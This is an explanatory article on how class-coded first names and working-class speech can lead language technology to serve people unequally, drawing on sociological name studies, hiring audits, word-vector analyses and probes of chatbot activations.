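# Class-coded names and unequal quality of service in language technology

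## Social class, names and unequal service in language technology

Language technology is software that helps people with language tasks: spell checkers, machine translation, search engines, dictation and, since late 2022, chatbots such as ChatGPT. A person's social class can affect what this software does for them in two ways. The software may produce a different result because the person's name hints at their class, or it may work less well on the way people of that class speak and write.

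Language technology can serve people worse because of their names or because of how they speak, as two imaginary cases show. Kayleigh applies for an office job in a country where people associate her first name with working-class families. Her letter is in faultless standard English, and the employer uses a language model to score it. If the same letter would score higher under the name Charlotte, Kayleigh's name has lowered her score, even though the model had no trouble processing her English. David, whose name suggests no particular class, phones his bank, where an automatic system transcribes what callers say. He speaks a working-class variety of English, and the transcript is so full of errors that he has to repeat himself until he gives up. This can happen even if the system has no information about his class, and the reason may just be that its makers trained it on too few speakers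 like him.

Kayleigh has a class-coded name, one that people in a society associate with a higher or lower class. David speaks a sociolect, the variety of a language typical of a social group, and at the bank he encounters a quality-of-service differential, which means that the same system works better for some groups than for others. These problems can occur separately or together, and fixing one doesn't fix the other. Deleting Kayleigh's name from the letter would help her but not David, who would benefit from more recordings of speakers like him. The distinction isn't always clear, because a model may treat a sociolect as a sign of class in much the same way it treats a name.

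### What a language model computes

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It reads text as tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. A common first name may be a single token, while a rare one may be split into two or three. Given the beginning of a text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training has already adjusted the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, until its predictions fit a huge collection of text. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and recalculates that list in layer after layer, mixing in information from the surrounding text. These intermediate numbers are called internal activations.

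A language model can learn to link names with social classes from its training text, without being given a table of them. If a name appears more often near mentions of council estates than of boarding schools, that pattern helps predict the next word, and training tends to preserve it. The resulting link between a name and a class is called a status association, and it can show up in the model's answers to questions about the name or in its activations. A model with a status association may not show a decision effect, which is a change in its score or choice when only the name changes. For example, it may correctly identify which of two names sounds posher and still give the same score to two letters that are identical except for the name.

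David's trouble also comes from training on existing material. A speech recogniser computes the most probable text for the speech it receives, and its parameters best fit the pronunciations and phrasings that were frequent in its training recordings. Where David's are rare, it can easily give a more common word a higher probability than the one he said.

### What social class is, and how researchers measure it

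*The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025), a survey of how people of different classes use language technology, defines socioeconomic status (SES) as the social and economic position of an individual or group. The paper adds that income, education, occupation and wealth typically influence SES but are often not enough to determine it. Research on language technology mostly uses "socioeconomic status" and "social class" interchangeably. It also mostly focuses on Western societies, and other systems of ranking, such as caste in India, follow different rules.

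The usual objective measures of social class are income, education and occupation. Britain's official scheme, the National Statistics Socio-Economic Classification, uses occupation and employment status, which is practical because surveys routinely ask about jobs. Its main dividing line separates routine and semi-routine workers on a "labour contract" from professionals and managers on a "service contract". In *A New Model of Social Class?* (2013), Savage, Devine and colleagues objected that the scheme leaves out wealth and the cultural side of class. They drew instead on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who distinguished economic capital (income and assets), cultural capital (tastes and credentials) and social capital (the people someone knows).

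Savage and colleagues used data from the Great British Class Survey, which the BBC ran on the web in 2011. It drew 161,400 complete responses, but traditional professionals were overrepresented (17.9% of respondents against 4.8% of a national sample) and routine workers were underrepresented (3.2% against 14.5%). The BBC therefore paid for a second survey, which put the same questions to 1,026 people face to face. Savage and colleagues built six variables from the answers: household income, assets, number of social contacts across a list of occupations, average status of those contacts, and two scores for cultural taste, one "highbrow" (theatre, classical music) and one "emerging" (gyms, gigs, video games). They then identified seven classes using latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for hidden groups of people with similar values on such variables.

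| Class | Share of population | Mean household income | Mean household savings | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 6% | £89,082 | £142,458 | 57 |
| Established middle class | 25% | £47,184 | £26,090 | 46 |
| Technical middle class | 6% | £37,428 | £65,844 | 52 |
| New affluent workers | 15% | £29,252 | £4,918 | 44 |
| Traditional working class | 14% | £13,305 | £9,500 | 66 |
| Emergent service workers | 19% | £21,048 | £1,138 | 34 |
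| Precariat | 15% | £8,253 | £793 | 50 |

These classes rest on the 1,026 interviews. Savage and colleagues gave each web answer a weight of 1/161,400, so all the web answers together counted as one person. The size of the web survey still makes the classes seem better supported than they are. *Impoverished Language Technology* (Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy, 2024), for example, describes them as the result of an analysis of 160,000 participants.

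Mills, in *The Great British Class Fiasco*, based much of his criticism on the small number of interviews. He calculated that, with so few, the "elite" could be 3% or 9% of the population. He also called the number seven an accident of sample size, and the method used to choose it supports him. Savage and colleagues chose the number of classes that minimised the Bayesian Information Criterion, k ln(n) − 2 ln(L), where k is the number of parameters in the model, n the number of people and L the likelihood of the data under the model. The first term penalises extra classes and grows only with the logarithm of n, while the gain in fit from a real but slight split grows roughly in proportion to n, so more interviews would probably have produced more classes. His third complaint was that the scheme partly sorts people by stage of life. The table's last column shows a mean age of 66 for the traditional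 working class and 34 for the emergent service workers, and a person could leave a class just by becoming too old for activities such as going to the gym.

Savage and colleagues replied in *On social class, anno 2014*, acknowledging limits to what the data could support but maintaining that the seven classes still shift sociology's attention from boundaries in the middle of society to the formation of elites. They may be right, but that focus is little help to someone testing a speech recogniser, who has to place ordinary speakers in the middle and lower ranges, where the scheme is least reliable.

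A different approach is to ask people where they think they stand. The MacArthur ladder is a drawing of a ladder with ten rungs. The people with the most money, the most education and the best jobs are at the top, and those with the least money and education and the worst jobs or none are at the bottom. Respondents mark their own rung with an X. Adler and colleagues developed the ladder in a research network on status and health that the MacArthur Foundation supported from 1996 to 2009, according to *Turning their backs on the 'ladder of success'?*, a study of how people respond to it. SPARQtools' *MacArthur Scale of Subjective Social Status Adult Version* (2022) converts the rung directly into a score from 1 to 10.

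*The AI Gap* used the ladder with 1,000 people, recruited mainly in Britain and the United States, and counted rungs 1 to 3 as lower class, 4 to 7 as middle and 8 to 10 as upper. The first main round recruited so many middle-class people that the second targeted the lower and upper classes, so the sample cannot show how large each class is. The cut-offs are a convention, and someone on rung 7 counts as middle class whatever their household earns.

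The ladder is quick and less intrusive than questions about salary, and it may catch aspects of status that income and education miss. But it doesn't measure the same thing as they do, and *Measuring subjective social status in children of diverse societies* cites several studies in which subjective and objective status correlated only moderately. Galvan, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *What Does the MacArthur Scale of Subjective Social Status Measure?*, call it the most widely used measure of subjective status but say that exactly what it measures is still unclear. For example, a doctoral student on a small stipend might reasonably choose rung 3 or rung 7.

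Researchers who collect text from the internet usually cannot ask the writers about their social class. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inferred class from topic instead. For the lower group they gathered Reddit posts and YouTube captions about poverty, benefits and frugality, and for the upper group material about pastimes such as golf and sailing. To exclude casual Reddit users, they required at least ten interactions spread over three or more of the chosen forums. As a check, they applied seven readability formulas to the Reddit posts, expecting harder text from the upper group, and six showed a significant difference in that direction. The differences were tiny, with averages of 7.04 and 7.18 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which expresses difficulty as an American school grade. The check confirms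 that the two sets of posts differ slightly in the way earlier research would predict, but it cannot establish how many members of a frugality forum are poor.

### Stereotypes, decisions and quality of service

"Bias" covers several kinds of harm that are useful to separate. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and grouped the harms it found into five categories. Two concern relations between people and effects on society at large, and the other three matter most for names and sociolects.

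Representational harms occur when a system reproduces beliefs that rank social groups unjustly, for example by stereotyping or demeaning them. In one of the review's examples, a larger share of online adverts containing the word "arrest" appeared in searches for Black-identifying first names than in searches for white-identifying ones. Allocative harms occur when a system withholds information, opportunities or resources, in areas such as jobs, housing, credit or welfare. The review mentions class directly here, noting that screening tools for child maltreatment can amplify existing bias against poor parents. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system performs worse for some groups. The review cites a study of speech recognition that found word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, or about 35 and 19 errors per 100 words spoken.

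If a model invents life stories in which Kayleigh is a cleaner and Charlotte is a barrister, that is a stereotyped description. The lower score for Kayleigh's letter is an unequal decision and may prevent her from getting the job. David's garbled phone call is unequal quality of service, and having to repeat himself is what Shelby and colleagues list as "increased labor". One kind of harm can lead to another. If an employer uses a similar recogniser to transcribe David's recorded job interview, the bad transcript may prevent him from getting the job, even though no one considered his name or class.

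*Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) instead follows an earlier scheme that treats poor quality of service as one form of representational harm. For class, a separate category seems better, because a faulty transcript need not portray anyone. The separation also keeps readers from mistaking a study of stereotypes for evidence about service.

### How little researchers had studied class

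Sociolinguists have documented links between class and language since the work of Basil Bernstein and William Labov in the early 1960s. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that builds language technology, paid little attention to these links. Cercas Curry and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, for terms such as "social class", "caste", "income" and "blue collar", and found 78 papers. After removing the many that mentioned class only in passing, they kept 20 or 21 (the paper gives both figures). That is roughly one in five thousand of the 105,862 papers that Ghosh and Wilson counted when they downloaded the archive's records in or around January 2025.

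Not all of the 21 papers study how class affects language. Four deal with technology for low- and middle-income countries without modelling language by class, and three collected information on status but left it out of their analyses. Most of the 21 measured only one or two aspects of class, usually income (nine papers) or education (five). One used restaurant prices as a proxy for reviewers' status. Many relied on averages for an area or a whole country, which are weak evidence of any individual writer's status. Five referred explicitly to two or three classes, but none of these used an objective measure to assign people to them.

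As its authors acknowledge, the search missed papers in other venues, where much research on speech recognition appears, and papers that mention class only in the body of the text. Neither gap is likely to overturn the finding, given how low the count is.

The closest thing to a newer count is Ghosh and Wilson's review of 189 papers on bias in AI from four leading venues over ten years. Gender featured in 79.9% of them, race or ethnicity in 30.2%, age in 20.6%, religion in 19.1% and nationality in 13.2%. They do not tally class, and they name two papers on caste as exceptions to the usual focus. The earlier count covers any paper that engages with class, while theirs covers only papers about bias, so comparing the two cannot show whether attention to class has grown. To explain the imbalance, Ghosh and Wilson note that researchers often say they study gender because large datasets with gender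 labels already exist. Class has few such datasets, and Cercas Curry and colleagues estimate that measuring it accurately takes at least four questions per person, some of which people consider rude to ask.

Papers from 2026 still describe class bias as understudied. *SocioEval* (2026), which introduces a test of socioeconomic bias in language models, finds that most existing bias benchmarks concentrate on race, gender and other characteristics, although two that it lists, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, contain some items on socioeconomic status. *ACID* (2026) calls the automatic detection of classism underexplored and supplies a collection of more than 1.15 million items from YouTube and Twitter in 14 English-speaking countries. More data alone will not make the studies comparable. *NLP for Social Good* (Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues, 2025) points out that most socioeconomic work in the field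 still depends on proxies such as mean income, education or unemployment, and that the choice of proxy varies from study to study. For example, "lower class" may mean people who place themselves on the bottom three rungs of a social ladder in one experiment and people who post in a forum about saving money in another.

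## How names come to signal social class

A name such as Kayleigh can suggest a class only because parents of different classes choose different names. Studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that French parents with different jobs, education, incomes and national origins do tend to choose different names. The difference is one of taste rather than money. As the French sociologist Baptiste Coulmont points out in *Prénom et structure sociale* (2015), few parents pick a rare name, but any parent could have it for free. Surnames, which parents mostly pass on rather than choose, can also signal class, as they do in Chile.

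### How a fashion acquires a class

Coulmont told Le Monde (2012) that a fashion for a name usually starts with journalists and entertainers. Families with plenty of cultural capital copy it, and then it becomes popular and is no longer exclusive to those families. *Vornamen als Systemindikatoren* (Johnson, 2025) describes names moving down the social scale in the same way in Germany, with exceptions such as Katharina and Alexander, which the upper classes have kept using for generations. The class associated with a name can therefore depend on when its bearer was born.

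Kevin was once the name French parents gave most often to baby boys, as the charts in Coulmont (2026), *Les prénoms en 2026*, show. France-Amérique's *In France, a First Name Is More than Just a Name* traces the fashion to American films and television, including *Home Alone*, whose young hero is called Kevin, and *Beverly Hills 90210*, which also supplied Dylan and Brandon. These names were especially popular with working-class parents, who took them from the screen rather than from higher-class families. In Germany, Kevin seems to have started with a higher status. The education researcher Astrid Kaiser told Quarks, a German science programme, that it was a good middle-class name until *Home Alone* came out, after which better-educated parents avoided it.

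In France, school-leaving exam results can differ widely by first name. Every year Coulmont calculates the share of candidates with each name who earned *très bien*, the top grade in the baccalauréat, which requires an average of 16 out of 20. In 2012 he used about 350,000 results. About 6% of all successful candidates earned the top grade, compared with a quarter of those called Madeleine, Irène, Côme or Ariane. Kevins rarely earned it, and none of the 125 Youssefs or 105 Nabils did. The pattern is fairly stable. Only 26 of 982 Dylans earned the top grade in 2015, and 17 of 601 did in 2016 (Livingston, 2016). *Smart Names* (Livingston, 2020) reports that about a third of some 550 Adèles earned it in 2020.

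These counts link names to grades, so class has to be inferred from the grades. That inference is reasonable, since Le Monde reports that 90.6% of teachers' children obtain a baccalauréat, against 38% of the children of clerical and service workers. Coulmont describes the most successful names as the ones that teachers and similar parents were giving eighteen years earlier, and he insists that the name itself has no effect on the result. But names also vary with family origin, which Youssef and Nabil indicate at least as much as class, and with the type of baccalauréat. Le Parisien (2013) reported, for example, that girls called Aliénor were three times as common in the literary track as among candidates overall. The French Ministry of Education's *Résultats et notes au baccalauréat session de juin 2025* puts the share of top honours at 13.4% in the general baccalauréat and 2.5% in the technological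 one, so part of the gap in grades between two names may come from the type of baccalauréat taken.

### What a name reveals about one person

Coulmont calls a first name a "fuzzy indicator" of social origin, and an example with invented numbers shows how fuzzy. Suppose that 10,000 families have a baby and 4,000 of them are working class. A certain name appeals to 3% of the working-class families and 1% of the others, so 120 working-class babies and 60 other babies receive it. The probability that a bearer comes from a working-class family is

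P(working class | name) = (0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 1.2 / 1.8 ≈ 67%.

Anyone who assumes that everyone with the name is working class will be wrong about one in three of them. Without the name, the best guess about a random baby is "not working class", which is wrong 40% of the time, so knowing the name is only a modest improvement. The result also depends on how many families are working class. If they made up 10% of the population and still chose the name three times as often as other families, only 25% of the people with the name would be working class, although it could still correctly be called a working-class name.

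A name can indicate the social class of the family a person was born into, but that person's own class may change. In 2022, French voters elected two men called Kévin to the National Assembly, one an insurance agent and the other a management consultant. Some commentators still took the name as proof that they came from "the popular classes".

Guessing someone's class from their name may be getting harder. About 75% of French babies were given one of the fifty most common names in 1960, but only 28.8% of girls and 32.2% of boys were in 2025. People now meet fewer bearers of each name, so they have less to base an impression on, although an unusual spelling may create an impression by itself.

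### The German prejudice against Kevin

Kaiser, of the University of Oldenburg, led the survey that made the name Kevin notorious in Germany. The Local reported that about 2,000 primary school teachers answered an anonymous online questionnaire. They consistently linked names such as Charlotte, Sophie, Alexander and Maximilian with strong performance and good behaviour, and Chantal, Mandy, Justin and Kevin with the opposite. One teacher wrote that "Kevin is not a name – it's a diagnosis!", and the remark became better known than the study. Holtbrink, Kastirke and Kathöfer (2010) reversed the remark in the title of their count of children's names in child-welfare cases, *Kevin ist keine Diagnose, Kevin ist ein Vorurteil!* (Kevin is not a diagnosis, Kevin is a prejudice).

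Kaiser concluded that working-class and immigrant children were clearly suffering discrimination. The survey can't establish that, because it measured what teachers associated with names, not how they treated pupils. A student at Oldenburg came closer to showing discrimination in her master's thesis. She gave more than 200 primary teachers children's written answers to mark from 1 to 10 for spelling, style, content and overall quality, and changed only the names on them. Kaiser told the Belgian broadcaster BRF that work signed Maximilian, for example, scored better than the same work signed Kevin.

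Outside school the German evidence is weaker. Lütkenhöner's *Hat Julia aufgrund ihres Vornamens Wettbewerbsvorteile gegenüber Ayse und Chantal?* placed small ads for a partner, for tutoring and for a flat in the names of twelve fictitious people. Ads under well-regarded German names drew more replies from possible partners and landlords than ads under poorly regarded German names or Turkish ones. But sex and origin tended to make a much larger difference than the class a name might suggest, and with only twelve people a quirk of one name could affect the result. France-Amérique reports a stronger effect in France, where a 2015 study by the Observatoire des Discriminations found applicants called Kevin 10 to 30% less likely to be hired than equally qualified applicants called Arthur. That range is wide, which is a reason not to rely on it heavily.

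### Names, race and class in the United States

American research on names has mostly been about race, and class has come in through the side door. Fryer and Levitt (2003), in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, analysed the birth certificates of more than sixteen million children born in California between 1961 and 2000. They measured how distinctively Black a name was with an index:

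Black name index = 100 × Pr(name | Black) / [Pr(name | Black) + Pr(name | white)].

If Black parents choose a name four times as often as white parents do, its index is 80. This is the same calculation as in the invented example, but with two groups of equal size.

In the 1960s, Black and white parents chose fairly similar names, and a Black family's circumstances predicted little about its choice. Distinctively Black names then spread quickly through many parts of the Black population in the early 1970s, a change that Fryer and Levitt attribute to the Black Power movement. By the 1980s and 1990s, these names had become linked with class, and the mothers who chose them were increasingly likely to be young, poor and unmarried and to have little education.

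Fryer and Levitt call names a strong signal of socioeconomic status for these later generations. The signal is weaker for any one person. Parents' education, neighbourhood income, health insurance and many other family circumstances together explained only 9.2% of the variation in the index among Black children born from 1989 to 2000. Names still gave some information beyond what was already known about a person. When Fryer and Levitt compared Black women of the same age and education in the same postal area, those with names that no white women had were 10 percentage points more likely to have been born to a teenage mother than those with names equally common in both groups.

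Birth records from New York show that Black names differ by class. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) compared the names DaQuan and Jabari. About 92% of the boys with each name have Black mothers, but only 12.8% of the DaQuans' mothers had attended college, compared with 56.8% of the Jabaris'. Only 18.9% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 received a name that Black mothers chose more often than white mothers did.

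### The correspondence audit

People answering a questionnaire know they are being studied and may adjust their answers. A correspondence audit avoids this by testing real decisions. Researchers write applications of equal quality, put names on them at random, send them to employers or landlords who have advertised, and count the replies. Because the names are assigned at random, any difference in replies too large to be a coincidence must be due to the names.

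The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004). They sent about 5,000 fictitious applications to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with white-sounding names received significantly more invitations to interview than otherwise equal applicants with Black-sounding names (summarised in Lütkenhöner, 2014). Later studies reused the names. Gaddis found 89 audits since 1970 that used names to signal race, 72 of them from 2010 or later. Some 37.5% reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or from a list in a popular book, and only 17.5% first checked how people perceived the names.

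Fryer and Levitt doubted that names do much lasting damage. They traced Black women born in 1973 and 1974 through their children's birth certificates. Women with more distinctively Black names were worse off on average, but almost all of the difference disappeared once Fryer and Levitt controlled for the women's circumstances at birth. A rise in the index from 50 to 100 went with a difference of only $100 in the average income of Black residents in a woman's postal area. The 2003 working paper concluded that the names had no negative causal impact. The published version, *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names* (2004), reports only that there was no negative relationship after controlling for circumstances at birth. The narrower claim is justified because birth certificates don't record wages and the method covers only women who had children in California.

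The two results can both be right. Fryer and Levitt argue that a name matters most before an employer meets the applicant, and that a discriminating employer would see the applicant's race at the interview anyway. They also cite an older survey in which only about 10% of people had found their job through an advertisement. These arguments are less reassuring when software rejects applicants before anyone meets them.

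### Race or class?

An employer who invites Emily to an interview but not Lakisha may be reacting to race, to an assumption that Lakisha comes from a poorer family, or to both. An ordinary audit can't separate these possible causes because changing the name changes both the race and the class it suggests. The two are confounded, meaning that they vary together.

Gaddis tested what people perceive in a survey experiment on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each of 7,881 respondents in the United States saw 20 first names from a pool of 200, either alone or with surnames common among white, Black or Hispanic Americans. Respondents typed the race or ethnicity they associated with each name. The table shows how often their answers matched the race or ethnicity of most mothers who chose the name.

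| Education of mothers who chose the name | Black names recognised as Black | White names recognised as white |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 91.8% | 64.0% |
| Middle half | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Highest quarter | 59.5% | 75.7% |

The difference for Black names remained after Gaddis controlled for how common each name was among Black mothers. Respondents seem to have treated signs of low status as signs that a person was Black. This is a problem for audit designers, because the names that signal race most clearly also tend to come from the least educated families. Names from better-educated Black families reduce that problem, but many employers won't recognise them as Black, and the audit may then underestimate discrimination. Gaddis suspects that something similar happened in one of three audits of job applicants with for-profit college degrees. That audit signalled race only through surnames,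 combined with generic or white first names, and found no racial discrimination, while the other two had quite different results.

That experiment was about race. *Signaling Class* (Gaddis, 2023) later measured perceptions of class directly, using 82,321 judgements from 7,695 respondents on 636 combinations of first names and surnames. The class of the families who typically used a name had a large effect on the class respondents perceived when the name signalled a Black person, but only a small effect when it signalled a white person. An American test that compares two white names may therefore be using a much weaker class signal than its designers expect, even if birth records show that the families who use those names differ in class.

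The broadest evidence comes from Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*. Across five surveys, 11,530 people gave 151,899 perceptions of 1,000 full names. In the first three, respondents judged how much education and income a person with a given name was likely to have. They ranked white and Asian names highest, Black names lower and Hispanic names lowest. These respondents had first answered questions about race, which could have prompted stereotypes, but respondents in the fourth survey judged only class and gave a similar order. On average, they placed white names between middle and upper class, and Black names between middle and lower or working class. The two groups of names overlapped little.

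In their fifth survey, Crabtree and colleagues gave respondents a person's education as well as a white or Black name, and asked for the person's class. The education was a high school diploma, a degree from a public state university or a degree from a private Ivy League university. Respondents still placed Black names lower when the person had the diploma or the state degree. The Ivy League degree narrowed the gap considerably but didn't close it. So adding a qualification to a CV does not reliably remove the class signal in a name.

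These studies overlap. Gaddis is an author of all three. The fourth survey ran on the same website and in the same twelve months as his 2017 experiment, with the same mix of 80 white, 80 Black and 40 Hispanic first names. All three studies also told people to think about what a name suggests. Employers reading applications get no such instruction and may not think about class at all, a limitation that Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge.

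### Can such names still measure racial discrimination?

Butler and Homola (2017), in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, defended the method with data on real behaviour. They reanalysed an audit in which American legislators had received messages from people with many different names. They used detailed public records to work out what each name could signal about socioeconomic status and political resources, and found no evidence that these signals predicted which messages got a reply. If legislators ignored the class signals, any difference in replies to Black and white names was probably a response to race.

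Crabtree and colleagues object that public records describe the people who have a name, while discrimination depends on what others believe about them, and Americans are often wrong about who is rich and who is poor. Gaddis's later study weakens this objection because it found that perceptions of Black names do follow the class of the families who use them. If legislators had cared about class, Butler and Homola's measures should therefore have picked up some of the effect. A harder objection to answer is that a legislator who assumes every Black correspondent is poor, whatever the name, would treat all the Black names alike, so a comparison between names could not detect that assumption. Failing to find an effect also does not prove that the effect is negligible.

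The defence is therefore fairly good for legislators answering their mail, but it does not settle the question for employers and landlords, who have more obvious reasons to care about an applicant's background. A landlord, for example, may worry about whether an applicant can pay the rent.

How much the confounding matters also depends on what a researcher wants to know. Crabtree and colleagues point out that assumptions about poverty may be part of how racial discrimination works. If an employer rejects Lakisha because he assumes Black applicants are poor, she has still lost the interview because of her race, and subtracting the effect of class would hide part of the harm. An audit with ordinary names measures that combined effect reasonably well. To isolate race or class, a researcher needs names that differ in only one of them, or a design that varies the two separately, for instance by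 adding information about education or income.

*Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) presents a public database that can help researchers choose names for their studies. It contains ratings of perceived race for 1,000 American first names and 21 surnames, and ratings of 336 of the first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. The characteristics people associated with names varied widely, even among names of the same race and gender. Elder and Hayes also repeated an earlier experiment on racial attitudes to show how much the choice of names matters. A study that uses only one name for each group may therefore be measuring reactions to those particular names.

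## How language models learn to link names with class

People learn which class a name suggests partly by meeting people with that name, but a language model learns it only from the words that writers use around the name, such as those for jobs, schools, homes and possessions. Researchers first measured these links between names and class in the word vectors of the 2010s, where the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and have since looked for them in the larger models behind chatbots.

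### From neighbouring words to positions in space

A word vector is a list of numbers, often about 300, that represents one word. Word2vec, a program from 2013, learns these vectors by moving a window of several words through a text. In one version, it predicts the middle word from the words around it, then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more probable next time. If a sentence says that Charlotte left boarding school for Oxford, the adjustment makes the vector for "Charlotte" fit a little better with "boarding school" and "Oxford". If "Kayleigh" appears more often near "night shift" and "council flat", thousands of small adjustments will make its vector fit better with those words instead.

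A language model can place the vector for a name close to the vector for "rich" even if the two words never appear side by side. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans explain in *The Geometry of Culture* (2018) that the vectors for "doctor" and "lawyer" will be close if both words appear near "work" or "job", even if they never appear in the same sentence. In the same way, the vectors for "Charlotte" and "rich" can move closer because both words often appear near "boarding school".

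These positions reflect what people write, which may differ from the facts. Music historians trace techno to Black artists in Detroit, for example, but it falls towards the white end of a Black–white scale in the vectors that Kozlowski and colleagues examined. The Americans they surveyed also placed it there. A name's vector will likewise depend on which people with that name get written about. A name that appears mostly in crime reports could have a low status in the model even if most people with that name are comfortably off.

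### The rich–poor axis

To place a name on a scale from poor to rich, subtract the vector for "poor" from the vector for "rich". The result is a direction in the space, and the name's score is the cosine of the angle between its own vector and that direction:

score(name) = cos(n, r − p) = n · (r − p) / (|n| × |r − p|)

Here n, r and p are the vectors for the name, for "rich" and for "poor". The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and the bars mean the length of a vector. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means the name's vector points more towards "rich".

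An invented example with two numbers per word shows the calculation. Let "rich" be (3, 1) and "poor" be (1, 3), so the axis is (2, −2). If "Charlotte" is (2, 1), the top of the fraction is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−2) = 2. The lengths are √5 and √8, so the score is 2 / √40, or about 0.32. If "Kayleigh" is (2, 3), the top is 2 × 2 + 3 × (−2) = −2, the lengths are √13 and √8, and the score is about −0.20. The positive score places "Charlotte" on the rich side of the axis, and the negative score places "Kayleigh" on the poor side.

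Kozlowski and colleagues averaged the differences of eight word pairs, including rich–poor, affluence–poverty and luxury–cheap, because an average is less sensitive to the quirks of any one word. Real scores are usually much closer to zero than those in the example, since two unrelated directions in a space of 300 dimensions are almost at right angles. The class axis accounted for 0.47% of the variation among vectors that word2vec had learned from 100 billion words of Google News. Words differ in so many ways that even the best possible single direction accounted for only 3.65%.

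The axis also overlaps with others. In American books from 1890 to 1910, its rich end pointed slightly towards "strong", "fortunate", "happy" and "beautiful". In such a space, a name that moved towards wealth would tend to move towards these compliments too, which is one way a link with class could turn into a judgement of the person.

To test whether the class axis matched people's views, Kozlowski and colleagues asked 398 Americans on Mechanical Turk to rate 59 everyday words on scales from 0 to 100. The words covered jobs, food, clothes, vehicles, music, sports and first names, and the class scale ran from working class to upper class. Across four sets of word vectors from different texts, the ratings' correlation with the class axis ranged from 0.40 to 0.60, compared with 0.78 to 0.90 for gender.

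One reason for the difference may be that people agree less about class, and the ratings did vary slightly more for class than for gender. Kozlowski and colleagues also suggest that pairs like rich–poor capture class less exactly than "he" and "she" capture gender. This seems especially plausible for names, because writers often use "he" or "she" to refer to a named person, but English has no pronouns that mark class, so a model has to infer it from scattered hints.

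For first names alone, the study took each pair that people had rated significantly differently and checked whether the Google News vectors ranked the two names in the same order as people did. They matched for 86.4% of pairs on class, 95.2% on gender and 100% on race. These are good results, but they rest on very few names. The paper's word list contains only seven (Aaliyah, Amy, Connor, Jake, Jamal, Molly and Shanice), though it shows 57 of the 59 words and may omit one or two names. The names also came from Fryer and Levitt's lists of the most distinctively Black and white names in California, so they were chosen to differ in race and differ in class only as a side effect.

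### Reading a user's class from a chatbot's activations

Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, while the activations of a modern language model depend on the surrounding text. Researchers can therefore ask what the activations contain after a particular user has written a particular message. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a direction w and a constant b from labelled examples. With h for the activations, it computes

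P(rich) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)).

This is close to the older method. The direction w serves the same purpose as "rich minus poor", but it comes from labelled examples instead of a subtraction.

The most relevant study for names is Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*. It covers four models with published parameters: Magistral (24 billion parameters, from the French company Mistral), Qwen3 (14 billion, from Alibaba in China), GPT-OSS (20 billion, from OpenAI) and OLMo 2 (1 billion, from an American non-profit). All four are small compared with the leading commercial models, whose activations outsiders cannot read.

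To train the probes, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti wrote 2,500 messages in which a user states a gender, a race (Black or white) and a class (rich or poor). Each message also mentions someone with different characteristics, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting the word "rich". Another 500 messages, taken from ordinary factual and programming questions, contain no information about the user. A quarter of all the messages were translations into ten other languages. For every message, the researchers recorded each layer's activations at the last token. They trained one probe per layer and characteristic and kept the layer that worked best, which was layer 20 of 40 in Magistral.

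The probes identified stated class almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98 in the three larger models and above 0.92 in OLMo. AUC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen rich user than to a randomly chosen poor one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

Such a high score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the message itself contains the answer. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) re-examined probes that Chen and colleagues had published in 2024, which read users' socioeconomic status, in three levels, from the activations of a Llama 2 chatbot. The better of two versions was right 97% of the time. Garg trained a classifier, with no language model, on only the words, word pairs and letter sequences in the same conversations, and it was right 96% of the time. GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 chatbot had written the conversations by playing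 users of a given status, so the clues were in the wording by design. The probes' accuracy therefore can't establish that the Llama model represents its user, though, as Garg notes, the result doesn't prove that it has no such representation.

A word counter could probably also do well on Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's messages, since the phrase "I'm poor" is enough to identify the user's class. Their better evidence comes from messages that never mention wealth. They wrote 25 messages for each of 50 occupations from American labour statistics, in which a user mentions having that job. They used the same probes to infer the user's class and compared the results with the occupation's hourly wage.

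| Model | Correlation of inferred class with wages | Correlation of inferred gender with share of women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 0.701 | 0.823 |
| Magistral | 0.430 | 0.785 |
| Qwen3 | 0.396 | 0.866 |

These are rank correlations, which equal 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The models must already have linked jobs with wealth along roughly the direction the probe found, because a classifier that had learned only the phrase "I'm poor" would have no basis for ranking bankers above nannies. The link is fairly strong in GPT-OSS and modest in the other two models, and in all three it is weaker than the link between jobs and gender.

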